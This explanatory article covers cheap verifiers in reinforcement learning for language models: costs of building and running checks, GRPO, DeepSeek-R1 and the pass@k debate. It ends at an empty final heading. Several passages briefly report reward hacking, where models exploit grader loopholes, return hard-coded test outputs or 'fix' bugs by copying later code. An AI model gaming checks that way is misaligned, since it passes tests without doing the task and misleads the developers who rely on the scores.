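# Cheap verification as the condition for turning compute into training data

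## What a verifier is and what makes one cheap

In machine learning, a verifier is any procedure that scores an attempt at a task. Examples include the rules of chess, the answer key to an exam, a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, another AI model, and a human grader. Verifiers matter to developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can generate attempts at almost any task for the cost of running the chips, but the attempts vary a good deal in quality. If a reliable and inexpensive verifier can identify the good attempts, those become training data, and a developer can get more of that data by buying more computing power ("compute"). Without such a verifier, the developer has to find data elsewhere, which for most of the history of language models has meant text that people wrote.

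### Imitation and the supply of text

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of mostly human text. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner classes this as imitation learning and notes that it naturally converges on human-level output.

For years developers improved their models by increasing model size and training text together, but the supply of text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year and web text about 3%. At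 those rates, compute grows 64-fold in three years and text grows about 9%.

Extra compute can go into a bigger model or repeated passes over the same text, but both help only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues held the text at 200 million tokens, too many passes or too many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made predictions on fresh text worse, because the models overfitted the text they had already seen. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values, combined with averaging the outputs of several models, let them do as well with about a fifth of the text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding random input tokens during training gave the equivalent of 1.3 times as much text, and that scarce text hurts larger models more. These savings are useful, but the need for text still grows with compute. By the usual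 rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, a fourfold rise in compute calls for twice the text. If compute rises fourfold a year, a fivefold saving would, by a rough estimate, cover a little over two years of growth.

Models can also write training text. Epoch AI, the research group behind the 300-trillion estimate, noted in 2024 that such synthetic data had reliably improved capabilities only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. In those areas, a machine can check the answers.

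### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning starts from a problem instead of a text. The developer lets the model try the problem, then adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. This requires a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, but not a worked solution. If a person must judge each attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, as Toner points out, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. If the check is automatic, the main limit on training becomes compute.

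Suppose the task is a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 42. The model being trained is the generator, or policy, and each complete attempt, including the working, is a rollout. The verifier checks the last number in the rollout and returns a reward, here 1 if the number is 42 and 0 otherwise. The solve rate, p, is the probability that the generator in its current state gets an attempt right. If 16 of 64 rollouts are correct, that suggests p is about 0.25. The solve rate changes during training.

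Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects, for instance because the model wrote "forty-two" and the check accepts only digits. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, such as a program that only returns hard-coded outputs for the test inputs.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an openly documented language model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second model trained to predict what people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that learned score with a fixed function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The training used about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half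 were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a short program could test. The run was small, but Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists it among the precursors of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The same report also has an example of false negatives. On a benchmark of competition problems, models often got the format of the final answer wrong, so the team began looking for the answer in three ways instead of one. Scores rose by up to 10 points, presumably mostly from correct answers that the stricter check had rejected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one way for RLVR to fail, which is that incorrect solutions pass the check, but this example suggests that false negatives belong on the list too.

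### The asymmetry of verification

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Jason Wei called this the asymmetry of verification in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and illustrated it with everyday examples.

Solving a sudoku can mean trying many candidates against the constraints. Checking a finished grid only means confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, which takes the same effort whether the puzzle was easy or hard. Anyone who wants to be sure of the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, has to do more or less the same addition again. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a couple of seconds to say, but finding out whether the diet benefits the general population would take years. Wei thinks the same is true of many scientific hypotheses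 and of essays full of factual claims, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

Complexity theory formalizes the gap between producing an answer and checking one, but the informal distinction is enough to clear up a common confusion about reinforcement learning. Toner objects to the common view that it suits questions with a definite right answer, saying this is the wrong test. Whether a reaction pathway yields a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding it requires a laboratory. Checking whether a poem satisfies a list of formal constraints is quick, even though many different poems could satisfy them.

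### Verifier's law and Karpathy's conditions

From the asymmetry Wei drew what he calls verifier's law, which holds that a task gets easier to train AI on in proportion to its verifiability. He adds a stronger claim, that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, in his account, comes down to five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
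- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

His reasoning is that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps with a lot of information in each. Slow checks reduce the number of steps, and noisy checks reduce the information in each one. He cites benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as evidence, since most are easy to verify and most have been solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, a benchmark that was hard to score would never have become popular. It is harder to tell whether the law predicts progress outside such tests.

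Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar view from the history of computing. Ordinary software automated jobs whose steps a programmer could specify. Neural networks, he argues, automate jobs whose results somebody can verify, because the network can practise them. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automatic process scores each one). Efficiency largely overlaps with Wei's speed and scalability. Karpathy adds resettability, which concerns the task more than the check. For example, a model that botches a real phone call to a bank can't undo the call and try again. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. The last is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it worth maximising.

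### Three costs

Calling a verifier "cheap" can mean that it takes few resources to build, that each run takes few resources, or that its errors do little damage. A verifier may be cheap in one of these senses but not in another.

Building tasks and environments is often the largest expense before training starts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that a task with its grader usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simulated website for a model to practise on costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000.

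The main limit on running a verifier is time. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), the model produced a proof step in milliseconds, but the proof checker, which ran on ordinary processors, took seconds to check it. This left the expensive graphics chips more than 90% idle. Running many checkers in parallel reduces the idle time, which is why Wei lists speed and scalability as separate properties.

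The harm done by a verifier's errors is the hardest of the three costs to predict. A false negative wastes a good attempt and trains the model away from something it did right. A false positive teaches it something wrong, and if the model can learn to trigger the error, further training makes the error more frequent. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of gaming as their top requirement. One described models that "fixed" a bug by looking up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Capable models usually find loopholes in a new grader, and closing them takes many rounds of work, which adds to the cost of building it.

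In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that $2,400 of compute is spent on each task, assuming 64 attempts at $7.50 each in each of five training runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a poor grader then wastes that compute. Their company sells such tasks, and the estimate uses a projection from 2025 prices, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

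### What an answer key does

An answer key takes work to create but makes every later check easy. Without one, checking a proposed answer to a hard competition problem may mean solving the problem. Once somebody has solved it and recorded the answer, checking an attempt means comparing two short strings, which takes almost no work and works equally well for every attempt. Wei describes this as front-loading the work. In trial runs on 7,473 school problems, the Tulu team trained on roughly 100,000 attempts, so it used each stored answer about 13 times. Under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions, each task serves 320 attempts, so even a $2,000 task adds only $6.25 to the cost of each attempt, less than the cost of the compute to generate it.

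Preparing good test cases also makes a program faster to check, because running it against them takes moments, while reading a stranger's code to see whether it works is tedious. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. In Wei's example, a request to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones speeds up the checking but can't rule out a name that isn't on it.

An answer key exists only for questions that somebody has already answered, so someone must answer any new questions before a key can cover them. A key also usually covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns full marks.

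### Six kinds of task compared

Unit tests, the usual verifier for code, run part of a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, while a pass shows only that the program handled those inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out more generally that many cheap checks test conditions that a correct answer must meet but a wrong answer can also meet, so a "fail" is more trustworthy than a "pass". Tests can in principle give partial credit for the share passed, but this is often impossible in practice because only one test needs fixing. Li and Shi examined 48 software-repair tasks and found that this was true of two-thirds of them.

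Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out that flattery has no effect on a proof checker's result.

Essays are hard to verify. A program can count the words or look for a required phrase, but it can't easily judge the quality of the argument. Better graders would not fully solve this problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that no fixed verifier can be fully accurate where people disagree about the right answer. If two competent readers give the same essay opposite verdicts, any rule that returns one verdict contradicts one of them. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online textbook on RLVR, Kian Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" and gives this as a reason for dictating the first seven chapters in person.

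In a drug trial, by contrast, doctors can largely agree on what would count as success, but they have to wait for the outcome.

On Wei's five properties and Karpathy's resettability, the six compare roughly as follows.

| Task | Agreed truth | Time for one check | Many checks at once | Noise | Graded score | Resettable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes, by the rules | Instant once the game ends | Yes | None in the result, though a win can include bad moves | Win, draw or loss | Yes |
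| Numerical answers with a key | Yes | Instant | Yes | Low: formatting slips, lucky guesses | No | Yes |
| Code with unit tests | Yes, for the tested behaviour | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Moderate: bugs that no test covers | Sometimes | Yes |
| Lean proofs | Yes, for the statement as written in Lean | Often seconds | Yes, with enough processors | Almost none | No | Yes |
| Essays | No | Seconds for a model, minutes for a person | Only with a model as judge | High | Yes, but judges rank differently | Yes |
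| Drug trials | Largely | Months to years | Few | Moderate: chance differences between patients | Yes, the size of the effect | No |

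## How generating, checking and training turn compute into data

Developers use verifiers in a loop. The generator makes several attempts at each task, the verifier scores them, and the scores guide a training step. The next round starts from the improved generator.

### Fine-tuning on accepted attempts

The simplest version of this loop is rejection sampling. The developer samples perhaps 64 attempts at each problem, discards the ones that fail the check, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, training it to predict their text token by token, much as in pre-training. Because the accepted attempts include the working, a developer who starts with an answer key containing only final answers ends up with worked solutions that nobody had to write.

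Zelikman and colleagues applied this to reasoning problems in 2022 with a method called STaR. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) credits them with first showing that it works. Yang's group asked how many accepted attempts each round should use when the total budget is limited. They proved that using the same number every round can leave the model short of the best achievable score however many rounds it runs, because the random error in each update never shrinks. The number should instead grow by a constant factor each round, since later rounds correct the errors of earlier ones and precision matters most at the end. Increasing the number also worked better than keeping it constant in their tests on image denoising and mathematics problems. A developer who keeps the loop running therefore needs more and more accepted attempts, so the compute needed to obtain each one matters.

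### Learning from failures too

Rejection sampling makes no use of failed attempts, while reinforcement learning usually does. The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the generator produces a group of attempts (16 in DeepSeek's runs), and the verifier gives attempt *i* a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

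Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Subtracting the mean compares the attempt with the generator's average performance on that problem. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard problems on a common scale. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, with rewards of 1 and 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failure's is about −0.26, so a rare success has a much larger effect on the model than a routine one.

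Training then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Increasing ρᵢ raises the total when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes any gain from moving ρᵢ outside a band whose width depends on ε, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. KL measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

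Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the good steps around it. PPO, an older algorithm, trains another network to predict the final reward from a partial attempt, so that credit can be assigned more precisely. This network is usually about as large as the generator. Guo and colleagues found that PPO could nearly match GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning, but the extra network took a lot of memory and computation. Developers have since modified GRPO. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation because that division introduces a bias, and DAPO, which filters out problems that no attempt solved.

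### What one correct sample costs

Suppose that an attempt costs g to generate and c to check, that the verifier never makes a mistake, and that the solve rate is p. Let E be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The developer always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The developer has to generate and check every one of those attempts, including the failures. If the verifier cost B to build and accepts M correct attempts before the developer retires it, the average cost is:

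cost per correct sample = (g + c)/p + B/M

If a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02), it needs an average of 50 attempts to produce a correct sample. When each attempt costs one cent and each automatic check costs a hundredth of a cent, a correct sample costs 50 × 1.01 cents, or about 50 cents, excluding the building cost. If a person checks each attempt for five dollars instead, a correct sample costs 50 × $5.01, or about $250.

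Cheaper compute also affects the two cases differently. With the automatic check, generation is 99% of the cost, so halving the price of compute nearly halves the price of data. With the human check, the same change saves 25 cents of the $250. Compute turns into data at a useful rate only when checking an attempt costs little compared with generating it.

The cost of building tasks can undo this advantage. At a 2% solve rate, a task that costs $2,000 to build and is attempted 320 times yields only about six successes, so building it adds more than $300 to the cost of each success. Using old exam questions with published answers avoids most of this expense, which helps explain why early training of this kind relied heavily on competition mathematics.

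### Why difficulty matters

A problem can be too hard or too easy to teach the model anything. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The attempts use compute, but their rewards provide no training signal. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of such a group is (1 − p)^G + p^G. For p = 0.02 and G = 16, that is about 72%. Making the group four times as large lowers it to 27% but takes four times the compute.

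Information theory gives a related limit. A pass/fail result carries at most H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A failure on a problem the model almost always fails provides little information. The table applies these formulas to the illustrative prices above and excludes the cost of building the verifier.

| Solve rate | Cost per correct sample, automatic check | Cost per correct sample, human check | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same reward | Bits per result, at most |
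|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.10 | $5,010 | 98% | 0.01 |
| 2% | $0.51 | $250.50 | 72% | 0.14 |
| 25% | $0.04 | $20.04 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 50% | $0.02 | $10.02 | 0.003% | 1.00 |
| 98% | $0.01 | $5.11 | 72% | 0.14 |

Correct samples take the least compute to generate in the bottom row, where the model has least to learn from them. Problems also move down the table as the model trains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same 7,500 or so mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Problems it solved in at least seven of the eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% of the training weight. To keep the loop productive, a developer has to keep finding harder problems that also have verifiers.

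### One bit at a time

A pass/fail check yields the most information at a 50% solve rate, and even then it yields only one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares this with pre-training, where the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable from the ones before them, so Ord puts the real figure at about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a long chain of reasoning took more than 10,000 tokens when he wrote, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. Overall, he estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less from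 an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pre-training.

The gap may be even wider in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model has to generate an attempt one token at a time, which uses the chips far less efficiently than reading existing text.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall well below them in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. He says partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though perhaps by only a few useful bits. The bits also differ in value, he argues, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pre-training teaches is detail like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

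Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had earlier made a similar inefficiency argument, develops this last point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He argues that reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as the outcome requires and leaves the rest of its knowledge alone. That is plausible if the model already has the relevant skills but uses them unreliably. Picking the best of a thousand strategies it already knows takes only about ten bits, far fewer than teaching it one of them from scratch would take.

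### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much a model can learn from a few bits of feedback. DeepSeek released it alongside R1 in January 2025, having trained it from the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. The company gave it no worked examples of reasoning between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question.

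The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key, or a set of test cases checked a program. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between the required tags. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. They also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such scores in long training runs.

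During training, R1-Zero's accuracy per attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest level of a standard mathematics test set rose from about 55% to 90%. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model examples of checking its own work.

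The run involved about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per accuracy check, they provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at Ord's 3 bits per token, which is about eight million times as much. The large gain in mathematics from so little information is hard to explain unless the bits were very well targeted. The company put the cost of renting chips for the run at $202,000, or about four cents per attempt, excluding the much larger cost of pre-training.

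R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then used rejection sampling, generating several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. For some questions where a fixed rule couldn't judge the answer, another model compared it with the reference answer. After removing messy text, DeepSeek had about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, fine-tuned the base model on the whole set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but it was far better at following instructions and answering open-ended questions.

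DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on the 800,000 examples, and those models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own. In this case the loop had produced a dataset that the company could store and reuse.

R1 improved less on coding tasks that were slow to check. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, its rating was 2029, compared with 1134 for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that evaluating software-engineering tasks took so long that they had done little reinforcement learning on them.

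### Does the loop only amplify what is already there?

The DeepSeek team credited much of its success to the base model. Pre-training had exposed the model to a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This raises the objection that the loop may make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new, if it can only reinforce solutions the model already produces.

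Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with solve rate p, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time until training raises the first rate to 60% and drops the second to zero. Pass@1, the ordinary score, would then rise from 2% to 30%. Pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem, which the original model would almost certainly have solved within 256 attempts.

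In experiments across mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

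A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. So the crossover seems to be real, at least for the models they tested. They also claim that the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. They showed that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but for only two problems.

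A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), attributes the losses to problems whose correct solutions are rare. With only a few attempts per problem, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it finds the right one. Chen and colleagues add that most updates don't improve pass@256. One success in eight attempts suggests a solve rate of around 12%, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on such a problem mostly narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the 5th and 20th passes through their data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

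Chen and colleagues also have evidence against the objection. Among problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, they found that a fair number became solvable during ordinary training, including some from a benchmark the model hadn't trained on. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid these gains in the totals. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO would have learned nothing from these groups of eight failures, but this version gave each failure a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group, which made the model less likely to repeat the failed approaches and more likely to try others.

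The refined method they built on this idea had more modest results. Its pass@256 equaled the base model's on one benchmark and was less than half a point higher on two others. On the 2025 AIME, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more solved. The method preserved what the base model could do, which standard training had not, but its results are weaker evidence of new ability.

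Training on another model's solutions has a larger effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tried. Cai and colleagues improved on their base models with far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in many attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A little extra data can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, but the new ideas here came from the teacher.

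Researchers still disagree about the effects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, but it also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training kept the trained model ahead of the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that the training changes which outputs they produce but not how they represent arithmetic errors. Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what much larger runs can do.

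The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, so the problems called "unsolvable" in these experiments are often ones the model solves rarely. The loop can extend to harder problems if training on those within reach raises the solve rate on the harder ones enough for some attempts to succeed. The harder problems then supply training signal too, and the model can practise on them in the next round. Chen's newly solvable problems suggest that this happens, though in standard training the losses outweighed the gains.

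Amplification is also useful in itself. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is useful only to someone who can pay for the 50 attempts and has a verifier to pick out the right one. The developer can do this searching and checking during training, so that the user gets a model that is more likely to be right the first time.

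## When checking is easier than producing

Complexity theory, which studies how much work a computer must do to solve different problems, defines precisely what it means for a task to be easier to check than to do. That definition doesn't imply that checking is easier in general, or that a language model will be good at it.

### Problems with quick checks

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is in NP. Checking a finished grid takes modestly more work as the grid grows, but every known method of filling one in takes exponentially longer in the worst case.

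Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Scott Aaronson notes the irony that this question is itself very hard to solve, though people could recognise a solution if they saw one.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same intuition to language models. It treats a reasoning problem as a search for a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. The model has to find the whole chain, while a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the one before.

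NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the intuition that checking is usually easier than solving applies only to those problems. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts (finishes instead of running forever), since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

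The proof in Scientific American starts from the assumption that some procedure can tell whether any program halts. A programmer could use it to write a program P, N bits long, that finds every halting program of up to 100N bits and collects their outputs. P then prints the smallest positive whole number missing from the collection, and halts. But P is a halting program of fewer than 100N bits, so its output should already be in the collection. This is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

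A more everyday case is a number with exactly two prime factors. Multiplying two large primes quickly produces such a number, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also provides the two primes, checking is easy.

The usual reply to the halting example is that the theorem applies to a checker that must give the right verdict on every possible program, and few checkers need to do that. A customer who wants a program that halts can require a proof with it and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Similarly, a developer collecting training data can have the verifier reject every attempt it can't confirm. The developer then loses some correct attempts and the compute spent on them, but no errors enter the data.

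The reply is weaker when a claim covers every possible case, or when somebody is trying to fool the checker. An engineer can confirm a security flaw by carrying out the attack, but confirming that a program has no such flaws requires ruling out every attack. Reinforcement learning creates a similar pressure to fool the checker, without anyone intending it, because it strengthens whatever passes the check. This pressure does no harm in Sudoku, because the rules fully define a correct grid and any grid that passes is therefore correct.

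### Defining the generation-verification gap

Complexity theory describes problems, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model checks answers better than it produces them. That matters when there is no answer key and the model has to serve as the verifier. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a quantity that measures how much the checking helps.

Let f be the generator, g the verifier, and J(f) the average true quality of f's attempts. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each attempt by a weight based on g's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

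gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

A pass/fail verifier gives accepted attempts a weight of 1 and rejected attempts a weight of 0. For a single problem, the gap is then the accuracy of accepted attempts minus the accuracy of all attempts.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator gives five answers. Three are the correct $10, so accuracy is 60%. The other two are $6 and $8, the latter because the model invented a $2 bonus. The verifier accepts only two of the correct answers and the $8 one. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 66.7%, and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

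The verifier in this example accepted one wrong answer and rejected one correct one, but filtering still improved the data because the verifier accepted two-thirds of the correct answers and only half of the wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything has no gap between the two shares, so filtering with it leaves accuracy unchanged.

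A generator that is already 99% accurate can improve by at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible. In the babysitting example, the gain is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is about 17%.

The gap measures the improvement in the data, but the model still has to learn from that data. If training reproduces the reweighted attempts with an error of at most ε, the next model improves by at least the gap minus ε. The measured improvement can also be larger than the gap. In the team's experiments, some models gained extra points only because training taught them to put their answers in the required format.

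### What the measurements found

Song and colleagues tested base models, which had only been pre-trained, from seven model families. For each problem, a model wrote 128 attempts and checked each one once. It never saw the answer key, which the team used only to measure accuracy. The team tried several ways of checking. A model could label an attempt "Correct" or "Incorrect", with the probability of "Correct" as the score, reason about the attempt before giving a score or a verdict, or compare attempts in pairs in a knockout tournament.

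The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models checking one another's answers to school arithmetic problems with the "Correct" or "Incorrect" labels. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Generator | Checked by 0.5B | Checked by 1.5B | Checked by 7B | Checked by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
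| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Filtering a model's answers generally improves accuracy more when the verifier is better, and less when the generator is better, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Filtering with the largest model raises the accuracy of the smallest model's data by almost 25 points, but raises the accuracy of its own data by only 2.4. When the smallest model checks the largest one's answers, filtering lowers accuracy.

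Song and colleagues report that the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, showed no positive gap from checking their own answers with nearly every method, although the 3.4 points in the table are an exception. With the steadier methods, such as scoring after reasoning, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, presumably because stronger models make fewer mistakes for checking to remove.

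Song and colleagues found that combining methods helped somewhat. When the 72-billion-parameter model kept only the attempts that passed three of its own checks, the gap was 3.65 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. The methods often disagreed about the same answer, so each caught some mistakes that the others missed.

Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. In models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds of self-checking and training, and larger models took no more rounds than smaller ones. Pass@k also fell for large k, as it did in Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Song's team suspects that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so settled on common wrong ones.

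Sudoku shows that a problem's complexity class is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a model can check answers better than it can produce them. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering roughly tripled the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. A short program could have checked every grid without error, but the models had to work through the rules in text, and most couldn't do it reliably. Complexity theory also describes how the work grows as puzzles get larger, so it makes no prediction about one small grid.

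### Facts and other awkward cases

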